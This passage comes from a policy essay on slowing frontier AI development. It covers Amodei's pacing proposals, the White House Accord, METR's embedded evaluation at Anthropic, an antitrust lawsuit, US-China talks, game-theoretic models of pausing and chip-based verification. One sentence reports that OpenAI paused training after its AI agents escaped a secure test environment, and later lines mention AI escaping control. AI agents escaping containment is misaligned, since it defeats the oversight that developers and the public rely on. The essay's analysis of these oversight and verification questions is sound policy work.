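2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei did not propose halting training, but he thought that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on making AI do what its makers intend.

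OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier (*‘All Together Now’ in AI* by Parekh, 2026, gives the order of events). Amodei did not put numbers on his proposals until November, so in September his rivals had no specific speed limit to accept.

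On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the deal as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia took part in the meeting, and the White House was considering whether to give the terms legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The terms are not currently legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

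Controls, audits and board oversight do not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Nvidia could join without changing its position on a slowdown. The Accord adopts the outside checks from Amodei's plan in a looser form, since a company can hire an auditor without giving the auditor the same access as an employee.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done alone

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit them to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement, and he suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could also hold back models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities.

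Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version of this wait. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before starting, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

OpenAI has also stopped training, but in response to accidents. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing for a second time because its AI agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. It will probably resume once it has fixed the problem, whatever its rivals are doing. Anthropic's delay is closer to pacing, though Anthropic will also decide for itself when to end it.

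The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures would gain, as Lifland reports:

| Measure | Who has adopted it | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Anthropic | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Anthropic, as an experiment | About 2 weeks until AI does all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
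| 60- to 90-day wait for every model improvement, from January 2027 | Nobody | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

A six-week wait would delay Anthropic's progress by only two or three days because its other research would continue. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Waiting periods cause little delay, they explain, because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. But they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results do not independently confirm its estimates.

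The delay may hurt Anthropic more than it improves safety. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race, and a product released six weeks late can lose customers even if the delay postpones dangerous AI by only two days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which the figure of two or three days leaves out.

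The mathematician Olle Häggström is less impressed. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50 (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

### Inspectors inside a company

Companies that promise each other to slow down need a way to check who is keeping the promise. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to this, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that, unlike outside testers, they could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to the staff. A tester who gets only the finished model would learn nothing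 about a more powerful one still in training.

METR was the first to try this on a large scale. Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Over eleven weeks, they worked the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw internal figures on computing, staff and AI use, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

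In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, the company called a speedup above two plausible, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

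METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report and took out most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A rival reading the report would therefore have learned METR's verdict but little of the evidence. This may be acceptable in an inspection between competitors, because each company needs to know whether the others are keeping their word but doesn't want to give away its own methods. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, but rivals would have to trust METR's judgement because they could not check it.

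Even with good access, inspectors and companies could easily disagree about the results. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. If a pact allowed each company up to 1.5 times its old rate, METR's best estimate would put Anthropic over the limit, but Anthropic could reasonably deny it. Inspectors could also be too late. METR published its doubts about the July models in November, and if capability were doubling every three months, it would have more than doubled by then. And six people could easily miss a project that nobody showed them.

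Some critics doubt that METR can check Anthropic at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees beside them to end up applying for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

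Both wrote before METR's reports came out. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and then published a less reassuring conclusion than the company's own. That is some evidence of independence, though it doesn't answer the point about authority. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. A law like the one Amodei proposes could require companies to give evaluators access, and Lifland supports that part of it. Until then, a company can end an evaluator's access, and it would be most tempted to do so when it had something to hide.

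### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they live in Florida and California.

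The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, making subscriptions worth less than they would be under full competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs want a court order ending the alleged agreement and damages of three times their losses (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

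The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other chief executives' replies as the acceptance. Amodei had written that some conversations would need a government waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that work between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the companies showed they knew they were coordinating when they raised the question of a waiver, and showed intent when they went ahead without one.

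The plaintiffs' case is weakest on what the companies allegedly agreed. Praising a rival's essay is different from promising to slow down, and Altman spoke of starting work to give the public confidence, which could mean better testing rather than slower progress. Lehane's remark is probably more damaging than Altman's. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand records of what the three companies discussed in those weeks.

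The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' fears are fake, but even sincere fears may be a poor defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry cannot exempt itself because it thinks competition is dangerous.

The case seems to be at an early stage. The press reports on it date from September, and none mentions a ruling.

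A company that decides on its own to slow down does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which helps explain why all the concrete steps so far have been unilateral. Anthropic can safely announce that it will wait 14 days. But pacing depends on conditional promises, such as an offer to wait 60 days if rivals do the same. If Anthropic made that offer and its rivals accepted, the plaintiffs would have much better evidence of an agreement.

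Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The second step of his plan would need a broader one. Companies would need permission to tell each other about unreleased models and to agree on the limit itself. They would also need permission to act together against a company that broke the limit, for example by refusing to rent it chips, which might otherwise count as an illegal boycott. The waiver would also have to block private lawsuits. Congress would probably have to act, because a Justice Department promise not to prosecute would not stop a subscriber from suing.

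The Defense Production Act of 1950 could serve as a model for an AI antitrust waiver. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that keep to the terms a defence against antitrust claims. Officials supervise the meetings, and similar supervision under an AI waiver could keep prices, wages and customers out of the discussion.

The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking Congress for an exemption, but getting one may be hard. Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune. The Accord he signed later that month is not an exemption.

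### Who gains from a slower race?

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race and would benefit from everything he proposes. A limit that held every company to the same rate of progress would keep them in their present order. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

Followers might still prefer such a limit to an open race. As the earlier doubling-time example showed, a six-month lead is worth more when progress is faster, so a limit set before the acceleration would freeze a smaller gap. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and a rule written the same way would hold back the leader while others caught up. But permanent second place may be worth little to a company whose investors expected it to come first, and nobody has offered the followers anything for accepting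 it.

Newcomers have more reason to worry. In its headline for *Anthropic Armageddon*, the Washington Examiner says Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Karpf also says that Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Anthropic and its partner, the consulting firm Accenture, each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up embedded evaluation, an amount few startups could match.

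In an earlier essay that Lawfare discusses, Amodei proposes lighter rules for small companies that are not at the frontier. This would protect a startup with a modest product but not one about to catch up, which would face the full burden just as it became a serious rival. Exempting it for longer could let it break up a pacing agreement, as newcomers have broken up many cartels. A public fund that paid for evaluators at every company might be fairer than either approach.

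A harder objection to answer is that a few companies would be dividing power over everyone else. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. Karpf asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and cites the former competition regulator Lina Khan, who thinks the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold the industry liable for harm. A pact between four or five developers would affect billions of people who had no vote on it, much as the Concert of Europe decided matters for Poles and Italians.

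Amodei replies that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. In his second essay he asks for a law rather than a private pact. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law. These are real concessions to the critics, but they all depend on Congress. An uncontrolled race lacks the public's consent too, since the same few companies decide how much risk everyone else runs. This is a better argument for public oversight of a slowdown than for letting the companies arrange it themselves.

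### Restraint without a division of power

In these exchanges, the companies have publicly discussed only one of the four kinds of sharing, joint restraint. So far, little of that restraint is joint, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's delays don't bind anyone else and the Accord doesn't set a pace.

None of these steps gives a developer any control over a rival. METR can review Anthropic's work and publish a verdict, but it cannot stop a training run. The board oversight in the Accord comes from each company's own board. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block dangerous models, which would move some control from companies to the state rather than divide it among rivals. The government has already used such power without any agreement. In June, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh.

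The companies also keep their proceeds separate. Anthropic pays SpaceXAI for chips and has pledged shares to a public fund, but neither arrangement depends on any company slowing down or compensates one that does. If Anthropic's next model comes out six weeks late and OpenAI wins its customers in the meantime, OpenAI won't have to compensate Anthropic.

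## Prospects for an agreement between the United States and China

American developers that agreed to slow down would still face Chinese competitors. If every American developer halved its speed while Chinese developers kept theirs, the average American lead of seven months would disappear in 14 months. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because a slower leader leaves them less to copy. Nobody knows how much they rely on copying, and no American company can check what Moonshot or Alibaba is training. The Chinese government could make its companies slow down, and the American government could legally protect American companies that agree to do the same. The last step of Amodei's plan is therefore coordination between governments.

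### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. In May they agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Officials held the first round in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments planned another round for November and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports.

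US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who will staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert.

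Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted minimum safeguards for AI but had not discussed what those would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

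The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump said in September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). He has also said that governing AI together with Xi would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But Xi's words commit China to very little, and the side that is behind has less to lose by calling for restraint.

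The two governments are also still competing over supplies. By the May summit, the United States had eased some controls on AI chips and China had suspended export controls on rare earths until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened chip controls again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. China can legally buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, but Bessent told CNBC that it has ordered few while it tries to build its own. If China succeeds in building its own chips, the United States will have less to offer in return for restraint.

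### When self-interest would favour a pause

Even purely self-interested governments might stop racing if they feared a disaster enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how much fear this would take. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if there is a disaster. *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* = 1. *C* is how bad a disaster is compared with how good winning is.

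A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, while one that wins after pausing causes none. Racing also brings an advantage in speed. In the main example, two equally capable states have even chances if they make the same choice, but a state that races against one that pauses wins 82% of the time. The formulas then give these average payoffs:

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
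|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race while the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pause while the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 3, each prefers to do what the other does, so they may end up both pausing or both racing. When *C* is 10, each would pause even if the other raced.

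For equally capable states, pausing is the best response to a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*))/2 − 1

where *B* is the speed advantage from racing. With *W* = 1 and *B* = 1.5, as in the main example, *C* must be at least 1.6. Pausing against a rival that races requires a *C* of at least 8.9.

Guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize makes pausing easier. If the loser keeps 30%, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Hostility makes pausing harder. Roussel and colleagues assume that losing is never worse than getting nothing, but a government might think its rival's victory would be as bad as its own would be good. In that case, the same formulas give higher thresholds of 4.2 and 18.7.

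In an unequal race, the leader can end up pausing alone. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both sides make the same choice, it pauses once *C* reaches about 1, even if the laggard keeps racing. The laggard races until *C* reaches 3.7, even if the leader has paused, so only the leader pauses between those values. Many American politicians fear this outcome with China.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster as bad as human extinction. They argue that fear is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Most of this evidence concerns scientists and the public in Western countries, but Trump and Xi would decide whether to make an agreement. Trump's statements suggest that he worries more about losing the lead than about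 such a disaster.

The model may also overstate the benefits of a pause, because it assumes that one of the two states will still build superintelligence afterwards and that it will be perfectly safe. A government that expected less from a pause would need to fear disaster more before agreeing to one.

### Keeping a lead or avoiding a race

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence well before China. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that such a race would defeat its own purpose. All three assume that the first state to build superintelligence could gain a decisive lead. They reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what would happen during the race to build it.

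Katzke and Futerman think a rival that shared this premise would have reason to attack before it lost, as in the preventive wars described earlier. Aschenbrenner's case requires the leader to finish before its rival is willing or able to act. A bigger lead might shorten the dangerous period, but it would also give the rival more reason to fear the result.

Aschenbrenner also disagrees with Katzke and Futerman about control. He thinks a healthy lead would let the United States use some of that time to work on safety, whereas a close race would force everyone to hurry. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state racing for dominance will be reluctant to use its lead this way. The size of the lead matters more than the leading country's intentions. A seven-month lead would be enough if making superintelligence safe took three months, but Lifland thinks it would take many years.

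Supporters of racing say that China will race anyway. One critic of a ban, cited by Roussel and colleagues, pointed to Alibaba's plan to pursue superintelligence and invest more than $53 billion. But a company's plan is not national policy, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint might provoke China into racing, though if they are wrong, the United States could lose its lead by pausing. Washington can talk to Beijing before settling this question, because an agreement with inspections would be useful in either case.

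The last disagreement is about what the winner would do. Aschenbrenner expects a democratic winner to offer China a deal: China would give up its own superintelligence projects in return for peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States will not use its power against it. Amodei described a similar strategy for a coalition of democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. China would have to trust that promise when it could no longer enforce it. Katzke and Futerman worry that Americans might not be able to enforce it either, because whoever controlled superintelligence could escape democratic checks.

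The argument for a lead gives the United States a good reason not to fall behind, but a weaker reason to go as fast as possible. Rendall and colleagues add that racing does not guarantee an American victory and increases the danger of war and of losing control of AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Neither state would have to trust the other's promises if each could stop the other from winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. Rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are large and vulnerable.

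This ability could work like a stalemate line in the game Diplomacy, which lets the weaker side hold out against the stronger. A state behind in AI could keep its independence without catching up. It could then bargain for a share of the benefits with less fear of losing everything.

Suppose peaceful coexistence is worth 50 to each state, dominance is worth 100 to the state that achieves it, and sabotage leaves each with 30. If the rival can detect and stop a bid for dominance with probability *q*, the bid is worth 100 − 70*q* on average. The leading state holds back only if *q* is above about 71%.

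The rival's threat of sabotage also has to be believable. If defeat is worth 0 to the rival, and sabotage is worth 30 without a war and −100 with one, then sabotage is worth 30 − 130*w* on average, where *w* is the probability that it starts a war. The rival would carry it out only if that probability was below 23%. If the leader had credibly promised the loser 20, the limit would fall to 8%. As in Diplomacy, making defeat less painful makes the rival less willing to block a leader.

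The rival has to attack first, whereas the defenders of a stalemate line only have to stay where they are. It would also have to decide when ordinary progress had become a bid for dominance. There may be no obvious moment to act, since AI improves in many small steps. Much of the work leaves few outward signs. Sabotaging one large training run might achieve little, just as delaying one by six weeks would barely slow Anthropic.

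The victim of an attack on a data centre might think it was the start of a larger war. Rendall and colleagues describe a related danger in which one side enters a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks have already compromised its systems, so both sides might expect to win. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make nuclear-armed states quicker to attack in a crisis.

AI could also advance too quickly for sabotage to be useful. If capability doubles every three months, a government that takes six months to notice a project and agree on a response faces a system four times as capable. By then, the developer may also have copied it to other places.

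Nuclear weapons might make sabotage less necessary. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find hidden submarines or build a perfect missile defence. Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts. If so, the United States and China already have something like a stalemate line against conquest, though it would not stop one from dominating the other economically.

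Threats of sabotage may be most useful for giving states a reason to accept inspections. A state that wants to avoid attacks on its data centres has reason to show its rival that it is not seeking dominance.

### Vetoes for more than two states

Other states already have some power to block a leader in AI, because companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make machines or parts needed for the most advanced AI chips. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues propose that less powerful states form an alliance against superintelligence. Its members would use trade restrictions to press the superpowers to join, and would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own security.

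A small state could make it safer for the United States and China to share power if neither could eliminate the other without its cooperation, as in the earlier coalition example. A state that has this power because it supplies parts would lose it once a superpower could make those parts itself.

The risk of a mistaken attack also grows with the number of states able to sabotage. If each had a 2% chance a year of attacking because of a false alarm, the combined risk would be about 4% with two states and 10% with five. A veto over permission to train would be safer, since a mistaken refusal would only cause a delay.

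Governments might one day be able to veto large training runs through the chips themselves. James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues (2025) have proposed adding a secure processor that blocks work that breaks agreed rules. If large training runs needed digital signatures from several governments, each of them could block a run without attacking anyone. But a government with a veto could use it to demand unrelated concessions, as parties in power-sharing governments sometimes do. Requiring four signatures out of five would prevent a single state from doing this, although the United States and China might insist on vetoes of their own.

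### What inspectors could check

Chips would be the best starting point for inspections, because few companies can make the most advanced ones. Manufacturers could report where they sent these chips, and inspectors could count them in data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because they need so much power and cooling.

In 2023, the US government required companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take about 32,000 H200 chips three months and draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. A state with 5,000 hidden chips would need about 19 months. If better methods cut the computing needed to a sixth of that amount, the hidden chips could do the same job in just over three months, so any limit on computing would have to fall as methods improved.

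Inspectors could also check what registered chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips regularly save a record of the model they are training. A developer would have to show that these records matched a training run it had declared. Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips. If 1% of a country's chips were working on a secret project, checking 300 would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This would work only if the country had declared all its chips.

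Software and research are much harder to inspect than hardware. Researchers can improve training methods through small experiments, and an inspector may not be able to tell whether AI agents are writing ordinary software or designing their own successor. A stolen copy of a model would be easy to hide because it fits on a few disks. The two presidents' promise about military AI is also hard to verify, because an army could keep a human in charge during inspections and change the software afterwards.

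Verification is also a problem for the side being inspected. The Chinese government would not want Americans looking through its military data centres, and American companies would not want Chinese inspectors near their models. Equipment that both sides had examined could report whether a rule had been broken without revealing anything else, but they would first have to agree on its design.

### How AI differs from nuclear and chemical weapons

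Governments have agreed to give up or limit dangerous weapons before, and several features made this easier.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Missiles, launchers and nuclear material | Declared stocks and factories | Chips and data centres, but not ideas or copied models |
| Civilian use | Nuclear power, which needs no warheads | A large industry that uses some of the same chemicals | Often the same models as military use |
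| Effect of a little cheating | Small between states with large arsenals | Usually small between strong armies | Possibly decisive if AI speeds up research |
| Pace of change | Years | Years | Months |

The Soviet Union and the United States could accept arms limits partly because neither needed to catch every violation. If each has more than a thousand warheads, 50 hidden ones barely change what would happen in a war. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was even easier to check because it banned a whole class of weapons, so finding a single one would have proved a violation. The two states destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise.

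Like AI, chemical technology has both civilian and military uses. A factory that makes pesticides may be able to make ingredients for nerve gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors into commercial plants while protecting trade secrets, which shows that governments can inspect a large private industry without closing it down. By 2023, the treaty's members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. But most armies considered other weapons more useful, so they gave up little. Syria used chemical weapons again after joining the treaty in 2013.

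Compared with these treaties, an AI agreement would ask states to give up something that might be far more valuable, and a small violation might do far more harm. One advantage is that an AI that escaped control could also hurt the state that cheated. A government that believed this would have a reason to obey the limits even when nobody was watching.

Lack of time may be the greatest difficulty. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, after two and a half years of negotiation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they face an emergency. If AI capability doubled every three months, it would double ten times during two and a half years of talks, so the two governments might have to agree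 on a temporary limit before settling the terms of a permanent one.
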